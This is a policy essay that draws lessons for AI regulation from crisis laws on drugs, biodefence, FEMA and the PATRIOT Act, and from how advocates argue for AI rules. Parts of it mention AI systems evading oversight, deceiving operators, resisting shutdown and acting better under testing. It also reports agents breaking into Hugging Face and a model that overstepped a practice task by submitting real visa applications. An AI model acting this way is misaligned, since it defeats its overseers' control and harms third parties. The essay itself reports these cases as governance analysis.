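The nuclear record offers some support, but nuclear power differs from AI. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, so an inspector can learn it well. The United States can also spread a nuclear loss across more than 90 reactors, but it may have only five or so leading AI developers. If five developers each contributed $10 billion after a disaster, the combined $50 billion would cover 0.5 percent of the $10 trillion in the earlier example.

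A limit on liability can also act as a subsidy. With a $50 billion cap, the company in the example would face an expected payment of $5 million instead of $50 million, so it would have even less reason to buy the $200 million safeguard. Critics of Price-Anderson also call its cap a subsidy. In 2016 Japan's government put compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, more than four times what Price-Anderson provides. A cap is easier to defend if victims get something in return, such as strict liability and guaranteed payment. It should also be higher than what the company could pay by itself, or Congress would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm.

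*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover the remaining losses as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. In the example, a fee of $950 million would cover the expected harm beyond the company's assets. To set the fees, officials would survey experts, including people at the companies, and reward honest answers. Developers would have reason to argue for low estimates, because putting the probability of the harm at 1 in 100,000 would produce a fee of $95 million, while 1 in 1,000 would produce one of $9.5 billion.

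Collecting the money in advance is still the best feature of the proposal, because some catastrophes would leave no courts to hear a claim and nobody to compensate. Trout suggests spending the fees on safety research. But under a fee, any developer that can afford to pay may release its model. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could pay $950 million, release the model and accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster on everyone else's behalf. Legislators who think no company should be able to buy that right would need to forbid the release or attach conditions to it.

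## Older crisis laws that met a different hazard

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress made that rule after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and in 1960 an official began using it against thalidomide, which caused a different kind of harm. Laws passed after the terrorist attacks of 2001 had more mixed results against a later hurricane and two pandemics.

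### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the deaths at 105. The law at the time did not require companies to test a drug for toxicity before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which should contain alcohol, and it had none.

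Reformers already had a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law and had settled most of their arguments about it, but it had stalled in Congress, as Ballentine explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). The deaths got it moving again. Public anger also changed the bill's drug provisions, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938.

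The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the FDA could refuse an application that lacked "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". That wording named no particular poison, and it let the required tests change as science did. Most voters would probably have been satisfied with a narrower law that banned diethylene glycol or required a test for sudden poisoning.

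### How Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in dozens of countries. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier. As a student she had worked in the laboratory that tested Elixir Sulfanilamide on animals.

By the standards of 1937, thalidomide looked very safe. Merrell claimed it had no lethal dose. Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, wrote, "No other substance can make that claim," according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. If the 1938 act had required only a test for sudden poisoning, the drug would probably have passed.

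Kelsey could ask wider questions. She wanted evidence on long-term toxicity because people often take sedatives for a long time, according to the historian Swann in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that her chemist colleague noticed mistakes in the translation of German documents, and that her pharmacologist colleague distrusted the animal studies because animals absorb thalidomide poorly. Many of the doctors' reports read like advertisements.

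The FDA's procedure was weaker than its standard of proof. If the agency did nothing for 60 days, the drug could go on sale automatically. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey wrote to Merrell on November 10, with the time nearly up, that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She restarted them several more times. When she rejected a second set of studies, Merrell's representative complained about the delay. She understood his frustration, but "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs", as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her.

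In February 1961 Kelsey read a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in the hands and feet of patients who had taken thalidomide. The nerve damage had no obvious connection with pregnancy, but Kelsey had studied how drugs pass from mother to fetus, and she asked Merrell for evidence that pregnant women could take the drug safely. According to Global Health NOW, Merrell had none because nobody had studied that use. In November the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, and Merrell gave up its application the following March. By then the drug had harmed thousands of children abroad.

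Kelsey did not predict the birth defects that thalidomide caused, but Merrell had to show that the drug was safe, so gaps in its evidence were enough reason for her to wait. If she had needed to prove that the drug was dangerous, her only evidence would have been some poor paperwork and a report of tingling fingers. Supporters of licences for AI developers want regulators to have a similar advantage.

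Luck helped too. Thalidomide was only Kelsey's second application, so she had no backlog, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and an Epidemic of Birth Defects*. She recalled that at least one other drug had reached the market because its 60 days ran out. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and began requiring proof that new drugs worked. The proof requirement wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative.

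The 1938 act had another gap, because it restricted sales but did little to control testing. While Merrell waited for approval, it supplied about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors and described the distribution as research. The FDA later counted 17 American babies with birth defects linked to the drug. An AI law that applies only once a model is released leaves a similar gap, because it doesn't cover the developer's internal use of the model before then.

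### Emergency powers after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded with several laws to speed up the development and use of vaccines and drugs. Three of them, passed between 2004 and 2006, shaped the response to later pandemics. The first was the Project BioShield Act of 2004.

One part of the act lets the health secretary temporarily authorise medical products that the FDA has not approved. According to *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 report from the Congressional Research Service, the threat must be able to cause serious or life-threatening disease. It must also be reasonable to believe the product works, its known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. The power covers emergencies involving a biological,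 chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. A virus is a biological agent whether a terrorist releases it or a traveller brings it home, so officials do not have to find an attacker before using the power.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, US officials used the emergency authorisation power in the Project BioShield Act of 2004 to make two antiviral drugs easier to distribute and to let younger children take them. They also authorised certain respirators and a diagnostic test (Congressional Research Service, 2009). In the COVID-19 pandemic they authorised tests, treatments and vaccines. The first vaccine became available this way in December 2020, about eight months before the FDA fully approved it. Marginal Revolution's *The Most Important Act of the Last Two Decades?* (2021) calls emergency authorisation the most important part of the act, although few people thought so in 2004.

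The power also caused problems. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, then withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work. The emergency rules also slowed early testing. Hospital laboratories could normally use tests they had designed without FDA review, but once the government declared an emergency they needed an authorisation. The FDA relaxed this requirement at the end of February 2020, after the virus had spread for several weeks with little testing.

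### Liability protection and the BioShield budget

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 protects people who make, distribute or administer emergency medical products from most lawsuits. The protection takes effect when the health secretary issues a declaration, and victims can then sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Officials used the Act in both pandemics, and it gave companies a reason to supply products quickly, before anyone knew about rare side effects. The FRONTIER Act would give its licensed AI assessors similar protection.

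Injured patients got much less from the arrangement. They can apply to a federal compensation programme, but generally only within a year of receiving the product. By mid-2023 the programme had received more than 11,000 COVID-19 claims and paid fewer than ten. A programme that pays so rarely gives patients little in return for losing the right to sue, though many of the claims may have been weak.

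Buying medicines in advance was the least flexible part of the system. Congress set aside $5.593 billion for BioShield purchases over ten years, so that companies would have a guaranteed buyer. But officials could buy products only against agents that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had found to be a "material threat" to the country. The 2014 list included anthrax, smallpox, plague, Ebola and nerve agents, but not influenza or any coronavirus.

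Officials committed about $3.3 billion of this money, including nearly $1.5 billion for anthrax products and $1.1 billion for smallpox products. Congress took back or transferred the other $2.3 billion. Only $137 million, about 2.4 percent of the original fund, went specifically to pandemic influenza, in a 2009 transfer. The other transfers paid mainly for research and product development.

The government sent out about 85 million N95 respirators from the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and did not replace most of them. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held roughly 12 million. Officials could use the emergency power to authorise additional types of respirator, but this could not make up for years without new supplies.

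A list can still help with a hazard that resembles something on it. BioShield paid for a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a related disease. The government used the vaccine when mpox spread in 2022, but by then most of the finished doses in the stockpile had expired.

Congress corrected part of the problem in 2006, when the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA can support products against pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases as well as terrorist weapons. As a result, the government already had an office experienced in contracting with vaccine companies in 2020. But Congress had to provide most of the money after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

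A pandemic may have been foreseen. Bird flu was spreading in Asia when Congress passed the PREP Act, and BARDA's remit names influenza. Former senator Richard Burr, a key architect of BioShield, told Bio.News that the growth of global travel had also influenced its design. Burr has an interest in presenting the law as far-sighted, and most of BioShield's money went to terrorist threats. Still, the two later laws are better evidence that Congress can deliberately widen a crisis law than that a narrow law will cover new hazards without being changed.

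### FEMA inside a department built around terrorism

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was an independent agency known mainly for its work on floods, storms and earthquakes. In 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose founding law put preventing terrorism first among its missions.

FEMA's new department was still formally responsible for every kind of disaster. Two presidential directives in 2003 called for an "all-hazards" approach, meaning preparation for accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. But one of them also called for a special emphasis on terrorism, and Congress wrote the same priority into the largest grants.

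The Government Accountability Office's *Homeland Security* (2005), published a few weeks before Hurricane Katrina, found that almost three-quarters of the money Congress gave DHS for police, fire and other emergency services in fiscal year 2005 went to three terrorism programmes. These received almost $2.4 billion, compared with about $960 million for all-hazards programmes. The two biggest terrorism programmes had grown from a combined $130 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion, while all-hazards grants rose more slowly. Of the 15 emergency scenarios that DHS used for planning, 12 were terrorist attacks.

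Despite the imbalance, some of the work also helped people prepare for hurricanes. The GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities DHS wanted were useful for both attacks and other disasters. These included every capability for response and recovery, since rescuers search a collapsed building in much the same way whatever brought it down. Five of the other six were for preventing terrorism, for example by collecting intelligence.

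Local officials tried to buy equipment that would serve both purposes, partly to keep it from "rotting on the shelf", as one put it. But 31 of the 39 departments that answered a question about DHS training, exercises and grants disagreed that these covered all hazards. The GAO did not choose a representative sample, so the answers show that the complaint existed in several states but not how common it was nationally.

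The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) has the best figures on exercises. FEMA's exercise budget had fallen by more than 90 percent in ten years, to under $200,000, while one large exercise cost at least $500,000. Only one employee worked on planning exercises. FEMA therefore joined exercises run by others, which usually included a terrorist attack. In one scenario, a radioactive "dirty bomb" went off just as a hurricane struck Texas.

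### Katrina and the dispute over its causes

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on August 29, 2005, and the levees around New Orleans failed. The Inspector General counted 1,326 deaths and more than 700,000 displaced people. FEMA provided record amounts of aid, but it had too few trained staff, unreliable communications and no good way to track supplies.

FEMA had known about the danger. In July 2004 it brought together more than 350 people to plan for "Hurricane Pam", a fictional slow-moving storm that flooded New Orleans. FEMA's leaders never approved the money for a second series of meetings on transport, communications and security, three areas that went badly after Katrina. The whole Pam project cost $1.5 million, about 0.06 percent of what the three terrorism programmes received in 2005.

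The Inspector General concluded that preparation for terrorism had overshadowed preparation for natural hazards. WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006) went further, reporting that the focus on terrorism had left the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) unable to deal with Katrina's aftermath. There is good evidence that this focus had some effect. Vacancies at FEMA rose after it joined DHS, and in 2005 another DHS office took over the grants through which FEMA had worked with state emergency managers.

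However, several of the weaknesses were older. FEMA held its last large exercise in 1998, while still independent. It had given up much of its control over state grants by 2000, and the Inspector General found almost no planning for catastrophic natural disasters before 2001. GAO's *Catastrophic Disasters* (2006) noted that many of the problems resembled those after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. It argued that factors such as leadership, training and resources might matter more than FEMA's place in the government.

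The Coast Guard's record also weakens the case against the reorganisation. It joined DHS in the same year as FEMA, and the GAO praised its rescue work after Katrina. But it had kept its own boats, aircraft and crews, while FEMA depended heavily on states and contractors. The new priorities probably made FEMA weaker when it was already weak. Nobody can say how many lives an independent FEMA would have saved, particularly since it was not responsible for the levees.

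Congress seems to have accepted a mixed explanation. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but gave most preparedness work and grants back to FEMA. The law also barred the Secretary from moving FEMA's main functions elsewhere and required FEMA's head to have emergency management experience. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) reported progress in many areas but found that FEMA was still not fully prepared for a catastrophe.

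### Which features helped

| | 1938 drug law | Emergency authorisation | BioShield purchases | DHS grants in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Anything that makes a new drug unsafe | Serious disease from a broad class of agents | Threats on a government list | Mainly terrorism |
| Who had to produce evidence | The manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer, to a lower standard | DHS on the threat, the developer on the product | Applicants, on how they would spend the money |
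| Could staff ask new questions? | Yes | Yes | Only about listed threats | Only to a limited extent |
| Did the money depend on the original type of threat? | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Later hazard | Thalidomide | Influenza and COVID-19 | Influenza and COVID-19 | Hurricane Katrina |
| Effect | Kept the drug off the market | Faster access to products | Very little | Some useful equipment, poor preparation |

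A general standard helped most clearly, because it let Kelsey refuse thalidomide and let officials authorise influenza drugs without a new law from Congress. The FEMA case shows that broad legal language can fail if the funding is tied to one hazard. DHS had instructions to prepare for hurricanes, but state officials who wanted a large grant had to address terrorism in their applications.

An AI agency could repeat that mistake. Congress might tell it to study all catastrophic risks, then give it $90 million to study the risk of biological weapons and $5 million for everything else. Its staff would become experts on weapons. If an AI agent later began altering its own training data, the agency would have the legal power to investigate but might have nobody who could read the logs.

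The disaster cases have no real equivalent to the burden of proof, because a hurricane has no manufacturer to bear it. AI has a developer whether the danger comes from a criminal or from the system itself, so drug law is the closer precedent. But officials also need enough time and expertise to judge what the developer sends them, and Kelsey's objections would have been much less useful if she had been reviewing 40 other drugs at the same time.

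The GAO found that emergency services needed similar skills after a bombing or an earthquake, but that preventing a bombing took specialised work. The same is probably true of AI incidents. A hospital has to isolate infected computers and restore its records whoever attacked it. Preventing the attack could mean catching a criminal customer in a case of misuse, or changing how a company trains its agents in a case of loss of control, so a shared budget for emergency response would not be enough.

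### How far the precedents apply to AI

People remember thalidomide because the law worked and the story is a good one. They are less likely to remember general safety rules that never stopped a hazard, or useful drugs that arrived late. Propranolol, for example, was available in Britain from the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1976. A fair judgement of the 1938 act and its successors would have to count the patients who suffered from such delays, and three chosen cases can't show how many there were. A law's breadth can also be a fault in itself, as when police use terrorism powers against ordinary crime.

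The new hazards were also fairly similar to the old ones. Thalidomide and sulfanilamide were both drugs that doctors could study in animals and patients, and anthrax and influenza are both diseases. Misuse and loss of control may differ more, since they call for partly different tests. Unlike a drug, an AI model could also recognise a test and behave better during it.

Standards of proof are another problem. By 1960 pharmacologists had long tested for toxicity, so Kelsey could tell Merrell what evidence was missing. An AI regulator with the same legal power but no agreed standard might refuse every model or accept whatever evidence the best companies offered.

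AI also moves much faster. Thalidomide's chemistry did not change during the 14 months between Merrell's application and the German withdrawal, but a leading AI company can replace its best model several times in that period. A regulator might still be asking about the first model when the company starts using the third internally. OpenAI's agents took less than a week to get from the open internet into Hugging Face.

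Kelsey's delay was valuable partly because other countries had already allowed thalidomide, and their doctors discovered the harm it caused. American officials could similarly learn from a modest AI accident abroad. They could not count on having time to learn from a severe loss of control, because a system that escaped in one country could reach computers in others within hours.

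## Arguing for broad laws by pointing to misuse

When Rep. Nathaniel Moran announced his incident-reporting bill in June 2026, two of its supporters gave different reasons for backing it. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, wanted the government to know when models develop dangerous capabilities, "like launching a cyberattack or helping build a biological weapon". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, warned of systems that could improve themselves, evade human oversight and enable attacks on infrastructure. The Gladewater Mirror printed both statements.

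The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers everything they mentioned. Its list of reportable activity begins with a model that tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown. Cyber capabilities come third and weapons fifth. Someone who read only Beall's statement might have expected a law about hackers and terrorists, although "launching a cyberattack" could also describe a model acting alone.

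Beall hid nothing, since Steinhauser's warning appeared in the same announcement. But an advocate who mainly fears loss of control may be tempted to talk only about weapons, because legislators already understand them. That might help a good law pass, but legislators might also grant a power without knowing what its supporters want it for.

### Four arguments for the same rules

Since 2023 advocates have relied on roughly four arguments for rules on advanced AI, and many of them use more than one.

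Some proposals stress national security. The Romney-Reed licensing framework of 2024 listed only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a national hub for AI incident reports that would cover almost any harm or near miss, but its example of a dangerous capability was "CBRN threats", meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

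Others call for holding technology companies accountable without focusing on a particular catastrophe. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for whistleblower protection because of concerns that leading AI companies stop employees from speaking out. When the draft Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026, ARI's president, Brad Carson, attacked its block on state laws, calling state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". ArcaMax reports that Steinhauser also opposed the block but praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control.

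A third argument is that the government needs a clear way to "shut down rogue AI models", as Rep. Ted Lieu said in July (Nairametrics, *AI Kill Switch*, 2026). Steinhauser, supporting Lieu's bill, spoke of a system that "slips out of human control" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

Finally, some people warn openly of extinction. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war but did not explain how extinction might happen, so people worried about engineered viruses and people worried about losing control of AI could both sign it. WLRN reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 wrote more bluntly that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

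### Which arguments persuade voters

Voters may take loss of control seriously, although advocates who talk about weapons first usually assume it sounds too much like science fiction. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. It found that 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Only 59 percent supported national-security testing of the most capable models, the lowest support among eight questions on federal oversight.

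The gap of 25 points or more doesn't measure the effect of the argument. The questions about control asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and many people agree with any statement that sounds sensible, whereas the testing question asked about a specific government programme. "Losing control of AI" may also mean different things to different people. A voter who thinks technology companies have too much power could agree without imagining an AI agent that disobeys its developer.

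A fairer test would describe the same bill to every voter and randomly vary the reason given for it. Half might read that the bill would catch models that help terrorists, and the other half that it would catch models that escape from their developers.

In the institute's most useful question, voters chose between no regulation and compulsory standards that would, among other things, prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control. They preferred the standards by 78 percent to 8 percent, with 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans in favor. The result doesn't show which danger persuaded people, but it does show that mentioning both didn't put many of them off. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

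Supporting a policy is different from being willing to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Messages about existential risk came last overall. The ranking is relative, so a low score means people preferred other messages. It doesn't show that the message turned them against regulation. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations. They ran the test in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face attack.

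That attack seems to have made loss of control easier to explain. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated a script as they listened to it. In late July the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack and reported "a sizable persuasive effect".

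Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. However, Engagious does not report scores or the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the attack may not explain all of the improvement.

Fear may not be the best way to win support for a law. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes Roniger's master's research at Oxford with 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message made people take the risk more seriously, but showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for gaining their support, though fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. Roniger warns that the study has too many limitations to support firm recommendations. Still, an advocate with five minutes might do better to explain what happens after a company files an incident report than to describe another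 catastrophe.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other harms

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

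The existential-risk stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point rise was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after the correction. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where they rated the impact 0.11 points higher.

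These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make people stop caring about present harms. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that concern about one AI risk generally reinforces concern about others. The small increases in the first experiment fit that view but are too inconsistent to prove it. The experiments also can't show how a committee divides its time or an agency its budget, where an hour or a dollar spent on one risk is unavailable for another.

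### The missing evidence on legislators

Advocates mostly want to persuade legislators, about whom much less is known. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, notes that researchers have studied political elites less than the public or AI experts. Local officials' views are also a poor guide to those of a senator who gets classified briefings and has to think about a primary election.

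No published experiment seems to have given members of Congress different reasons for the same AI bill. Even a good one would have few participants. If 100 members took part and half heard each argument, the margin of error on the difference in support would be about 20 percentage points. An advocate who says that senators will listen only to arguments about bioweapons is therefore relying on experience from meetings. She may be right, but her experience may predate July 2026.

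### The objection to leaving out the main reason

Suppose an advocate thinks the greatest danger is an AI system that escapes from its developer, but she warns a senator only that AI could help people make nerve agents. The senator votes for a bill that lets officials halt a company's internal research. Two years later, officials use that power against a model that has never helped anyone make a weapon. The senator might have voted for the bill anyway, but nobody gave him the chance to consider the power he was granting.

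Voters have the same complaint. In a democracy they are entitled to judge the reasons for a law as well as its text, partly because the reasons help them predict how officials will use it. If they later discover a hidden purpose, they may distrust the next proposal from the same people, even if that proposal is honest.

Suspicion of hidden motives can do damage even without proof. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon, an organisation with funding from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on existential risk, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices. Critics said the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers. Placing outside experts in congressional offices is common and legal, but many readers probably remembered the billionaire behind the money better than any argument about AI.

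Weak evidence on misuse can also support controls that people want for other reasons. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023) describes an exercise in which participants asked open-weight models how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. A version without safeguards gave some of them much of the information they needed. But the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much the model had added.

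The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this criticism in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) and argued that much of the research cited against open models had similar problems. A 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, did compare teams with and without AI models, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their attack plans were. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers should measure how much risk open models add compared with existing technology.

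The critics were right about the evidence from 2023, but that evidence doesn't show what newer models can do, and the Active Site trial of mid-2025 models was inconclusive. Someone who wants to restrict open-weight models because nobody could recall a misaligned one should therefore give that as her reason. If her public case depends on biology and the next trial finds no benefit from using the models, her case fails, even though the result doesn't affect her real concern.

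Critics have also accused AI companies of regulatory capture, or using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. An editorial in *Nature* that year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called such "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive.

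Ng suspected the companies because regulation would help them, and President Trump has since suspected them for the opposite reason. In September 2026, after several AI leaders called for a slowdown, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

A company's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule is good. Seat belts would save lives even if their manufacturers had lobbied for the laws requiring them. But legislators still need to check whom a rule would help, whichever risk its supporters cite.

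### One rule with several reasons

People can honestly support the same rule for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in a 1995 article of that name. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans owe it to nature, and others because a rare plant might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without settling which of them is right.

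Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They argued that people concerned about AI's immediate effects and people concerned about its long-term effects should cooperate on policies both groups want, without first resolving their disagreements. A duty to report incidents suits this approach well because it can win support from a general who fears foreign hackers, a researcher who fears deceptive models, and a trade unionist who distrusts technology companies.

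The focus groups give this defence some support. Engagious found that participants backed six policies, including incident reporting and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Legislators who don't believe in loss of control therefore don't have to change their minds before voting for a law that covers it.

The defence works only if the bill's text states what the law covers. Moran's bill does this, because it explicitly covers resistance to shutdown. A bill that let an official regulate "serious AI risks" might attract just as many supporters, but they could each have a different law in mind.

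These agreements can also break down once officials have to spend money, because the general and the researcher will want to hire different specialists. The law can prevent some of these disputes by giving each risk its own budget.

### Delayed-notice searches under the PATRIOT Act

Even clear text may not be enough, as with the USA PATRIOT Act. President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Section 213 lets investigators with a warrant search a home secretly and tell the owner later if immediate notice might cause harm, such as the destruction of evidence.

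The section explicitly applies to any federal crime. But the act's full title described its tools as "required to intercept and obstruct terrorism", and terrorism dominated the debate. Figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts show how investigators used the power. The counts for 2010 and 2013 include requests to extend the delay.

| Fiscal year | Requests | Terrorism cases | Share |
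|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 763 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 2010 | 3,970 | 37 | 0.9% |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 51 | 0.5% |

Most of the requests concerned drugs (84 percent in 2013). At a Senate hearing in 2009, Senator Russ Feingold complained that Congress had rushed the act through in response to terrorism, not ordinary crime. David Kris of the Justice Department replied that the power was meant for criminal cases, so its use against drugs didn't surprise him.

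Both men had a point. Kris described the law correctly, and some courts had allowed delayed notice before 2001. A secret search may also be justified in a drug case. But many citizens had accepted the act as a response to terrorism, and members of Congress had little time to study a long bill. In July 2003 the House voted 309 to 118 to cut off money for these searches, but the measure never became law. In 2006 Congress kept the power but required that owners normally be told within 30 days and that statistics be reported annually.

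An AI law passed in the weeks after a biological attack could cause similar resentment if its sponsors spoke only about terrorists but officials later used it mainly to inspect companies' AI research agents. Even if the inspections were lawful and worthwhile, opponents could say that Congress had never debated them. Sponsors could reduce this risk by describing both uses before the vote and requiring officials to publish how often they used the power for each.

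### Choosing, omitting and misstating a reason

Choosing which risk to emphasise is usually fair. Nobody can explain every part of a bill in a two-minute statement, and Beall could reasonably mention biological weapons to an audience that cares about national security. An advocate who does this should still describe the rest of the bill fully if anyone asks.

Omitting a purpose of the law is harder to defend, especially when the advocate thinks it is the main one. The defense depends largely on whether the stated reason would justify all the power the law grants. The danger that a customer will use a model to make a pathogen is a good reason to test the model before release, but a poor reason to inspect how AI agents change the next model's training code. An advocate who wants those inspections should make the argument about loss of control to legislators, even if that loses a few votes.

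Leaving loss of control out of the argument can also defeat the purpose of a broad law, because officials and judges may apply the law only to misuse. Officials who have heard only about weapons may not prepare for anything else, much as the Department of Homeland Security prepared mainly for terrorism after it absorbed FEMA. A judge interpreting an unclear passage may look at what the sponsors said and read the passage narrowly.

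Misstating the reasons for a law is wrong, even if the law is good. An advocate who told a committee that a trial had proved chatbots let novices make viruses would be asking for votes based on false evidence. So would one who described Moran's bill as only about weapons. Legislators who found out would have good reason to doubt everything else the advocate had said, including what was true.

Small changes in wording can also turn a fair emphasis into a false account. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) is an accurate headline about the timing. Nairametrics calls the bill a direct response to recent incidents, including the hack, but the sponsors had drafted it before the hack became public. They could honestly say that the attack showed why their bill was needed, but not that it gave them the idea.

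### What advocates could say after July 2026

The Hugging Face attack gave advocates an actual event to describe. It did not by itself make loss of control a respectable subject, since Steinhauser was already talking openly about it in June. But Lieu could now point to the previous week when he said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue," and by September two House members had put "Rogue AI" in the title of a bill.

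Carson's argument also changed. In June he defended state lawmakers as a check on technology companies. In September he urged Congress to listen to the developers who wanted to slow down, in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026). Amodei had published his call for a slower pace five days earlier, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed with him.

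Another incident gave the government a more direct interest. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately report incidents involving their models.

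A month earlier, Trump had called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His administration could reject that claim and still want to know when an AI model was submitting forms to the State Department. Advocates can now argue for reporting loss of control without having to persuade anyone that extinction is likely or pretend to care only about weapons.

Advocates of broad AI laws may now be tempted to do the reverse and use a story about rogue agents to promote rules aimed at misuse. For example, someone who wants to restrict open-weight models could cite the Hugging Face attack. But the model that carried out most of that attack was unreleased and running at OpenAI, so a ban on publishing model parameters would not have stopped it.
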